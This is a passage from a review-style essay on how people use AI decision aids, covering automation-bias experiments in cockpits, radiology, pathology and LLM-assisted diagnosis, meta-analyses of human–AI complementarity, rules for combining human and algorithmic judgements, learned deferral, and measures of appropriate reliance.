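| Makes the best choice in each case | 60 | 76 |
| Makes the best choices possible while following the AI 50 times | 50 | 70 |
| Follows the AI in a random half of cases | 50 | 50 |

A person who follows the AI in a random half of cases gets 26 fewer cases right than the best possible score (76 − 50). Guo and colleagues would attribute 6 of these to following the AI too rarely (76 − 70), which they call reliance loss, and the other 20 to following it in the wrong cases (70 − 50), which they call discrimination loss. Encouraging this person to trust the AI more would be a poor remedy, because most of the loss comes from failing to tell when the AI is likely to be right.

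Under the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, even a person who makes the best choice every time would have 24 mistakes, because she follows the AI in 12 cases where it turns out to be wrong and rejects it in 12 where it turns out to be right. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original interpretations did not account for.

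Their method measures the loss, but it can't distinguish between someone who lacked the information to choose better and someone who had it but failed to use it, so it can't show whether the person was biased. It also allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it suits yes-or-no questions better than numerical estimates, for which an average of the two is often better than either.

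## Why do people follow advice that is wrong?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking the available evidence, is a common explanation for why people follow an AI when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this tendency in pilots flying simulated flights in computerised cockpits.

Wrong advice can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error happens when someone acts on a false output without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because the software marked healthy tissue that would otherwise have looked normal to her.

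### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

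Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction at another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six.

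The students followed the aid even when an accurate gauge on the same screen contradicted it. Excessive faith in the aid can't easily explain this, because they thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

A decision aid can cause errors that people would rarely make without it and still reduce the total, as this one did. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students with it responded correctly to 83.0 on average, compared with 71.9 for students without it. This gain outweighed the losses on the events where it failed, so their overall score was 88.7 out of 100, against 83.7. According to the abstract of the journal article *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people without the aid did better on a monitoring task, but in the NASA figures they did better only on the events where the aid failed.

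### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

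| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't transfer directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

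The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would have less than a 3% chance of getting its first ten cases all right (0.7¹⁰), so the radiologists could reasonably have expected far fewer errors than they got.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI with realistic faults. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates visible. Without a time limit, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they had the AI.

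The percentage of tumour cells matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25%. In 67 of the 560 readings with the AI, the expert's estimate crossed that threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. This corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38. These changes therefore added slightly more errors than they removed, even though the AI made the estimates more accurate on average.

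Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 new errors divided by all 560 readings. Those readings include all the cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice must be higher. But some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, because experts who judge the same image twice don't always agree with themselves, and nobody in the study judged the images a second time without the AI.

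Language models write fluently, which could make errors in their advice harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

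Graders scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and doctors with the faulty ones 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since only half of the cases contained an error, scores probably fell about twice as much on those cases as they did on average.

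NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although using it was optional. Training didn't make the doctors immune to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

### Looking less, or giving too much weight to a number

Reduced attention is the obvious explanation for omission errors. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they read 60 mammograms, first without an AI and six weeks later with a commercial one. In 14 cases, the AI failed to mark the cancer. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

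The readers' eyes did come to rest slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47. But a drop of about 6% seems too small to explain so many extra missed cancers. Perhaps the readers looked at the tumour and took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. If so, they were weighing evidence badly, and telling them to look harder would not help much.

False marks did not mislead these readers. On 14 cases where the AI had marked something that was not cancer, they correctly cleared a median of 39%, up from 21% without the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But everyone used the AI in the second round, so the order of the rounds may have affected the results. If readers had become less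 willing to recall anyone by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women.

Radiologists can look at less of an image and be more accurate. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With an AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they spent longer on the region that contained the lesion. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Looking where the AI directs them saves effort when it is right, but radiologists who get used to doing so may miss a tumour that is somewhere else.

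Anchoring could explain why people follow wrong numerical advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' model of experts' final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55, which they call an anchoring effect. However, the best weight for good advice can be 0.5 or more, so moving almost halfway towards the AI's estimate isn't a bias in itself. Classic anchoring experiments use numbers that carry no information about the answer, so any shift towards them is a bias.

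The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less than when it was good. This could be anchoring, or the experts may have used the estimates sensibly but been only partly able to tell good ones from poor ones.

### Hurry, effort and blame

Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. In both conditions, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 readings. These wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4), but with only 19 cases in each condition, this is weak evidence.

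People may also accept a wrong answer because rejecting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to flag wrong figures and also correct them accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Both groups had the same tables to check, so the extra work must have discouraged people from finding errors or from admitting that they had found one.

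Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. This counts against the idea that people follow wrong advice merely because they don't care enough, although a bigger bonus might have worked. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the study measured, and sceptics caught more errors. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so making people more sceptical might not help them catch more errors.

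Following advice can also protect people from blame, which gives them a reason to follow it even when they don't believe it. Albright explains Kentucky's bail decisions this way. Protection from blame can't be the main cause of the laboratory errors, since Skitka's students had no angry public to fear and still followed most of the false instructions. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists diffusion of responsibility and leaving the reasoning to the machine among the possible causes. The trial measured how much accuracy the doctors lost, but it can't separate the effects of these two causes.

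### When checking doesn't pay

Following a system that is usually right may be sensible even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. Suppose a system is right in 98 of 100 cases. A reader who wants to catch the two errors has to check all 100. Suppose each check takes five minutes, and she notices 80% of the errors but wrongly overrides 5% of the correct answers. The table compares this system with one that is right in 75 of 100 cases. All the figures are invented.

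| | System right in 98 of 100 | System right in 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if she accepts everything | 2 | 25 |
| Errors she catches | 1.6 | 20 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 4.9 | 3.75 |
| Errors left after checking | 5.3 | 8.75 |
| Minutes of checking per error caught | 313 | 25 |

With the better system, she spends more than five hours checking for each error she catches, and ends up with more errors than if she had accepted every answer. Checking reduces errors only if she changes fewer than about 1.6% of the correct answers to wrong ones. Even then, whether checking is worth the time depends on how serious an error is. A hospital might pay for five hours of work to find one missed cancer, but nearly every check will seem unnecessary to the person reading the scans.

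The assumption that she notices 80% of the errors is probably generous. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rarer. He was writing about cancer, which is present in about 0.4% of women screened in North America. If the same applies to a system's errors, improving the system will make its remaining errors harder to catch.

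Rational trust could therefore explain some of what researchers call automation bias. It fits the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and perhaps the doctors who used ChatGPT. It fits Skitka's students less well, because they could check gauges that were always right. But checking a gauge meant looking away from the moving target, so effort may have mattered more than trust.

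### Advice that fits a prejudice

People's existing beliefs may also determine which wrong advice they accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran survey experiments on public-sector decisions in which other evidence contradicted the advice. Some participants believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The algorithm's advice did not have significantly more influence, so the experiments did not support automation bias in the sense of deferring more to machines than to human experts. Participants might still have deferred too much to both.

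Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested *selective adherence*, or following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In one experiment, participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to the danger. That is possible, but the original result may also be less robust than it looked.

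If selective adherence does occur, an even-handed algorithm can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose an algorithm recommends investigating 20 out of 100 families in each of two groups. If officials follow 90% of its recommendations for the group they already suspect and 60% for the other, they will investigate 18 families in the first group and 12 in the second. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss this difference.

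Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied the reverse process, in which people pick up a system's bias. In one experiment, people judged whether the faces in a display looked happier or sadder on average, and leaned slightly towards "sad". A model trained on their answers had a stronger bias in the same direction. New participants who worked with the model then began to lean towards "sad" in the answers they gave before seeing the model's answer for that display. Beck and colleagues cite this research as evidence that working with an AI can amplify biases more than working with other people does.

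Once a person has absorbed a system's bias, her first judgement will often match its advice. Measures of reliance that start from that judgement will then record no influence.

### What experience and accountability change

In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the system's suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The two groups did equally well when the suggestion was right, so the very experienced radiologists weren't simply ignoring the system.

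*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger effect of experience in nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely reported an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false report. Thirty such readings per group are too few to establish that experts are immune, and Dratsch's results suggest they are not.

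Confidence protects less reliably against wrong advice. The pathology experts relied less on the AI if they had been confident when working alone, but more if they were confident while using it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When only their confidence had changed, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so a doctor can become more confident in a diagnosis without looking at the image again.

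Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a later experiment by the same research group, students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded.

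## Can a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone?

Students in Skitka's flight task handled more events correctly with an automated aid than without it, despite the errors it caused. This is augmentation, in which a person does better with an algorithm than alone. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events, so if it could have carried out its own instructions, it would have done almost exactly as well as the students who used it.

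Complementarity is harder to achieve than augmentation, because the person and the algorithm together have to beat whichever of them does better alone, not just the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that so many studies find augmentation because the AI is usually more accurate than the participants, who could improve just by always following its advice. If people can do no better than that, it is hard to see why anyone should involve them, unless the law or ethics requires it.

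### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments appearing between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

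On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures these studies used, an organisation would typically have done better to find out whether its staff or its AI was more accurate and use only that one.

The results varied widely and depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both, with an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone, with an average *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single paper, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In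 identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI, which could explain why complementarity is more common when people outperform the AI. But the definition of complementarity would produce some of this pattern anyway. Any improvement on people's own performance counts as complementarity when they are better than the AI, but when the AI is better, they must improve by more than the gap between them. The AI's help improved performance by 14 percentage points for people reading hotel reviews and 9 for people identifying birds, yet only the bird task reached complementarity.

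Results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the average *g* for combinations compared with the better of the person or AI alone was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it was 0.19. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks wasn't, since it came from only 34 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, makes the evidence sound firmer than it is by stating that collaborations on many creative tasks were often better than people or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks may suit combinations because they mix work that needs human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked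 an answer.

An average score can also miss the reason for involving a person. A referee in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare, serious errors. Suppose an algorithm alone makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, 3 of them fatal, and a doctor using it makes 15 errors, 1 of them fatal. By the usual measure, adding the doctor makes the results worse, but most patients would want her there. The published paper accepts this point and recommends measures that give more weight to serious errors. However, the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people do catch the rare, serious errors.

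### What the dates leave out

The search for studies ended in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the experiments used older systems that classified images or predicted outcomes. Language models can now do more kinds of work, which could help by creating new ways to divide a task between a person and an AI. But they have also become more accurate, which could make it harder for the two to do better together than the AI does alone, since this is harder when the AI is already much more accurate than the person.

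Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The earlier result therefore seems to hold for generative AI too, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

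The new estimate of complementarity is less certain than the size of the project suggests. The analysis includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171, from 54 experiments, have a measurement of the AI alone. Most researchers who study generative AI have measured only whether it helps people, and those who also tested it alone may have chosen unusual tasks. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and accepted only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

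Both analyses describe the arrangements that researchers happened to test. In the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when there was some division of labour, but nobody randomly assigned this feature across studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain the better results. The studies may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions that gave participants the right answers as they went along.

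### Eight ways a decision can turn out

An average loss doesn't show where a combination went wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) offers a way to find out in cases where a person answers first, sees the algorithm's answer and then gives a final answer. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. The table gives the counts for each pattern in two of the paper's seven medical studies, one on knee scans and one on videos of patients with ulcerative colitis.

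| Person's first answer | Algorithm's answer | Final answer | What the person did | Knee MRI | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong, like the algorithm | 82 | 182 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected an error that both had made | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly kept her own answer | 238 | 345 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly switched | 46 | 174 |
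| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly switched | 21 | 141 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly kept her own answer | 202 | 494 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that both had given | 11 | 15 |
| Right | Right | Right | Stayed right, like the algorithm | 947 | 2,933 |

In the knee study, radiologists looked for lesions with the help of a simulated algorithm. Of the 1,548 decisions counted, the radiologists alone got 1,181 right, the algorithm 1,242, and the radiologists with its help 1,196. The algorithm therefore helped them slightly, but they would have done better to accept all its answers. (The paper describes 12 radiologists and 120 scans, which would make 1,440 decisions, not 1,548.)

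The final decision's shortfall of 46 against the algorithm comes from the four rows in which only one of them was right. When the radiologist and the algorithm disagreed, she rightly kept her own answer 202 times and wrongly kept it 238 times, a net loss of 36. When they agreed, she corrected a shared error once and dropped a shared right answer 11 times, a net loss of 10.

The radiologists rightly switched 46 times and wrongly switched 21 times, a net gain of 25. Subtracting the same 10 leaves the final decisions 15 ahead of the radiologists alone.

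Campagner and colleagues prove that a combination reaches complementarity exactly when both of these totals are positive. If the person never abandons an answer she shares with the algorithm, she only has to keep her own answer rightly more often than wrongly, which they call Human Correction, and switch to the algorithm's answer rightly more often than wrongly, which they call Algorithmic Correction. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a final decision that is more accurate than the algorithm must also be more accurate than the person.

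Researchers can use these theorems to decide what to count. The theorems hold for any set of decisions with known right answers, whatever the people were thinking, so there is little room to dispute them. But because they hold in every such case, they can't predict whether a new system will reach complementarity or explain why an old one failed.

In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors rightly kept their own answer 494 times and wrongly kept it 345 times. They rightly switched 174 times and wrongly switched 141 times. The final decision was right in 3,653 of 4,336 cases, compared with 3,583 for the doctors alone and 3,467 for the algorithm alone, so the two together did better than either alone (complementarity).

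It did so even though the doctors switched to the algorithm's answer in only about a third of the cases where the algorithm was right and they were wrong. More than half of their gain came from correcting errors that they and the algorithm had both made. If a question has only two possible answers, as the theorems assume, the doctors must have corrected these errors by rejecting an answer that the algorithm had just confirmed. They may simply have benefited from looking at the case again, which would have helped them without any algorithm.

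### Three successes in seven studies

The table lists all seven studies, with the share of right answers in each.

| Task | Algorithm | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Final decision | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
| Heart traces | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | No |
| Risk of gastrointestinal bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | No |
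| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes |

All seven studies found augmentation. Complementarity appeared only in the three where people alone were more accurate than the algorithm, which matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

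Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from stepping in to correct it. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly. In those four studies, people who started out right and saw wrong advice kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time. They lost far more accuracy by sticking to wrong answers than by giving up right ones. In the knee study, the algorithm could have corrected the radiologists 284 times, but they accepted the correction only 46 times. This looks much more like the discounting of advice that psychologists have found elsewhere than like deference to a strong algorithm.

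Five of the seven studies used simulated algorithms, which limits what they can show about real ones. Complementarity depends on whether an algorithm's errors fall on cases that people find easy, and researchers who simulate an algorithm decide where its errors fall. Both studies of real systems found complementarity, but the spinal study, which had by far the largest gain, included only 288 decisions.

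### Why accuracy can't supply the rule

If people are poor at choosing between their own answer and the algorithm's, a designer might want to set a rule for combining the two. Knowing how accurate each is overall isn't enough to find a good rule. A doctor and an algorithm may each be right 80% of the time. If they are wrong about the same patients, no choice between their answers will help, but if they are wrong about different patients, a good choice could help a great deal.

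More detailed information about each of them may not be enough either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an algorithm who each give a calibrated probability for every case. They ask which fixed rules for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will always do at least as well as the less accurate of the two. They prove that only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet even this low standard. Averaging the probabilities can fail, and so can going with whoever is more confident.

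In an invented example, two hospitals each have 150 patients, and the doctor and the algorithm give every patient either an 80% or a 40% chance of being ill.

| Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Patients | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 20 | 0 |

At both hospitals, the doctor gives 100 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 80 of them are. She gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are ill. Her estimates are therefore calibrated, and if she treats anything above 50% as a "yes", she is right about 110 of the 150 patients. All of this is also true of the algorithm.

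Suppose each hospital goes with the more confident estimate, so that 80% overrides 40%. This rule is correct for 130 patients at hospital B but only 90 at hospital A, which is worse than the doctor or the algorithm alone. If the hospitals instead answer "yes" only when both estimates are 80%, the results are reversed, with 130 correct at hospital A and 90 at hospital B. A hospital can't choose between these rules by looking at the doctor's record and the algorithm's record separately. It needs past cases that show both estimates alongside the outcome.

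The theorem has an exception for certainty. A calibrated doctor is always right when she gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so she can safely overrule the algorithm in those cases. Meehl's broken leg is an example. The exception doesn't cover a probability of 95%, because her 95% may be too high in the cases where she disagrees with the algorithm.

Peng and colleagues prove that such rules can fail, but they don't show how often. Their result applies to rules chosen without knowing how the two parties' answers relate. The remaining options are to make sure the two judgements are largely independent or to learn from data how they relate.

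### Combining judgements without a conversation

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical model to combine people's answers with those of machines. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition systems sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The people saw neither each other's answers nor the systems'. From pictures with known labels, the model estimated how accurate people and systems were, how well their confidence predicted their accuracy, and how closely human and machine confidence rose and fell together. For each new picture, it then used the person's and the system's answers to calculate the most probable label.

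Pairs of one person and one machine often did better than pairs of two people or two machines. Outperforming these pairs is a tougher test than the usual definition of complementarity, since two people generally do better than one. The mixed pairs did better because people and machines had difficulty with different pictures. The correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65–0.75 between two machines. A machine somewhat less accurate than a person could therefore be a more useful partner than a second person.

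Confidence ratings helped because they indicated whether to believe the person or the algorithm about a particular picture. For the most distorted pictures, combining their labels alone gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding both confidence ratings and a correction for the categories each tended to mix up raised this to 74.8%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, using the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers as its confidence.

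The gain disappears if one partner is much more accurate than the other. In the tie-breaking method of Berger and colleagues, a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI and both people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first person and the AI are both right in 64 and disagree in 32. The second person decides about 26 of those 32 correctly, which makes about 90 right answers in all. But if the AI is right 90% of the time and each person 70%, the method gives about 87 right answers, fewer than the 90 the AI would get alone.

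In practice, people and AI tend to make related errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and they were right, people who received its advice directly did much better, keeping their own answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the second person's advantage when it was right outweighed the disadvantage when it was wrong, and tie-breaking beat advice by about 4.5 percentage points.

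A person given advice has to recognise when the AI's answer is better than the one she has just committed to, whereas a person judging independently only has to do the task, which she may be trained for. That probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison isn't quite even, since tie-breaking used a second person in 22–49% of cases and the advice condition never did. Tie-breaking also didn't always beat the AI alone, though it narrowed the gap in datasets where people with advice did worse than the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper on the same method, likewise finds that success seems to depend on people and AI making uncorrelated decisions.

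### Learning who should decide

Another approach is to give each case to either the person or the algorithm. The simplest version gives people the cases in which the algorithm's confidence is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI was more accurate overall than a majority vote of human raters. On the low-confidence cases, however, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. When people rated those cases and the AI rated the rest, the combined ratings were more accurate than either kind alone.

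This worked because people stayed fairly accurate on the cases where the AI's confidence was low, which won't be true of every task. Suppose an algorithm correctly reads 60% of scans with faint tumours and 75% of scans with a metal implant, while a doctor correctly reads 55% and 95%. The algorithm's confidence is lowest on the faint tumours, so a rule based on confidence would pass those scans to the doctor, who is even less accurate on them. The rule should instead pass her the scans with implants, which she reads more accurately than the algorithm does.

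In learned deferral, a system learns from past cases both how to classify cases and which ones to pass to a person. Each training case needs the true answer and the answer a person gave. The system is penalized for its own errors on cases it keeps and for the person's errors on cases it passes on. It can therefore be poor at cases the person handles well, as long as it passes them on, so the best model for deferral may not be the most accurate model overall.

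Peng and colleagues describe this as one way around their theorem, because the training data show how the two parties' answers are related. They also describe a related method by Alur and colleagues, which finds groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and uses a person's judgement to distinguish between them. In bail, this would mean checking whether a judge's view of defendants with identical files predicts who returns to court. If it does, the judge has useful information that isn't in the files.

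The data requirement is also the main weakness. A court can't fully apply either method because of selective labels. Finding the best division can be difficult even with complete data. Campagner and colleagues cite work by De Toni and colleagues showing that it is computationally infeasible in general, so practical systems have to use approximations.

A learned division of cases also reflects a particular person and a particular algorithm at one time. If the hospital replaces the algorithm, the old records no longer show which cases the doctor handles better than the algorithm does. If the new algorithm is more accurate, there may be very few such cases, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated for fact-checking.

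## Do explanations, confidence scores and changes of procedure help?

An organisation that shows people an algorithm's advice on every case needs them to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. Designers have tried adding explanations or confidence scores, changing when people see the advice, and telling people afterwards whether they were right. Some of these remedies only make people follow advice more often, or less often, whether or not it is correct, and this can easily be mistaken for success.

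Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree about whether each of 100 patients is ill, so either the doctor or the algorithm is right each time. The algorithm is right in 60 cases. These figures are invented.

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Wrong advice she follows | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Her right answers | 50 | 54 |

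With the explanation, the doctor follows more advice but is no better at telling good advice from bad. She still gets four more patients right, because the algorithm is right more often than she is when they disagree. If the algorithm had been right about only 40 of these patients, the same change in her behaviour would have led her to get four fewer right.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of AI systems that explained their answers. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. People alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would have improved their results, which may account for some of the early enthusiasm about explanations.

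### Which measures reveal the problem?

Raees and Papangelis compare the measures used in the 22 studies they reviewed. Sixteen studies report the accuracy of final decisions, which rises in the example above, so the example would count as a success. Eight report how often the final decision matches the advice, and eight report how often people switch to the advice after disagreeing with it. Both rates also rise in the example, but neither depends on whether the advice was right.

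Reporting both over-reliance and under-reliance does reveal the problem. In the example, the doctor accepts wrong advice more often (70% instead of 50%) and rejects right advice less often (30% instead of 50%). A researcher would call the explanation harmful from the first change alone and helpful from the second alone. Thirteen of the 22 studies measured over-reliance, and five of these did not measure under-reliance.

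*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes another pair of measures for cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong. In the example, the first rises from 50% to 70% and the second falls from 50% to 30%. Two of the 22 studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which also classifies cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, much as Campagner and colleagues' eight patterns do.

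The two figures still have to be compared, because a gain on one may only reflect a loss on the other. A rough test is to subtract the share of wrong advice followed from the share of right advice followed. In the example, the difference is zero with or without the explanation. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the explanation has not reduced the doctor's discrimination loss.

Sometimes no remedy can help. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when an AI's errors are random and undetectable, a person does best to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than she is, and never follow it if it is less accurate.

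### Explaining the answer

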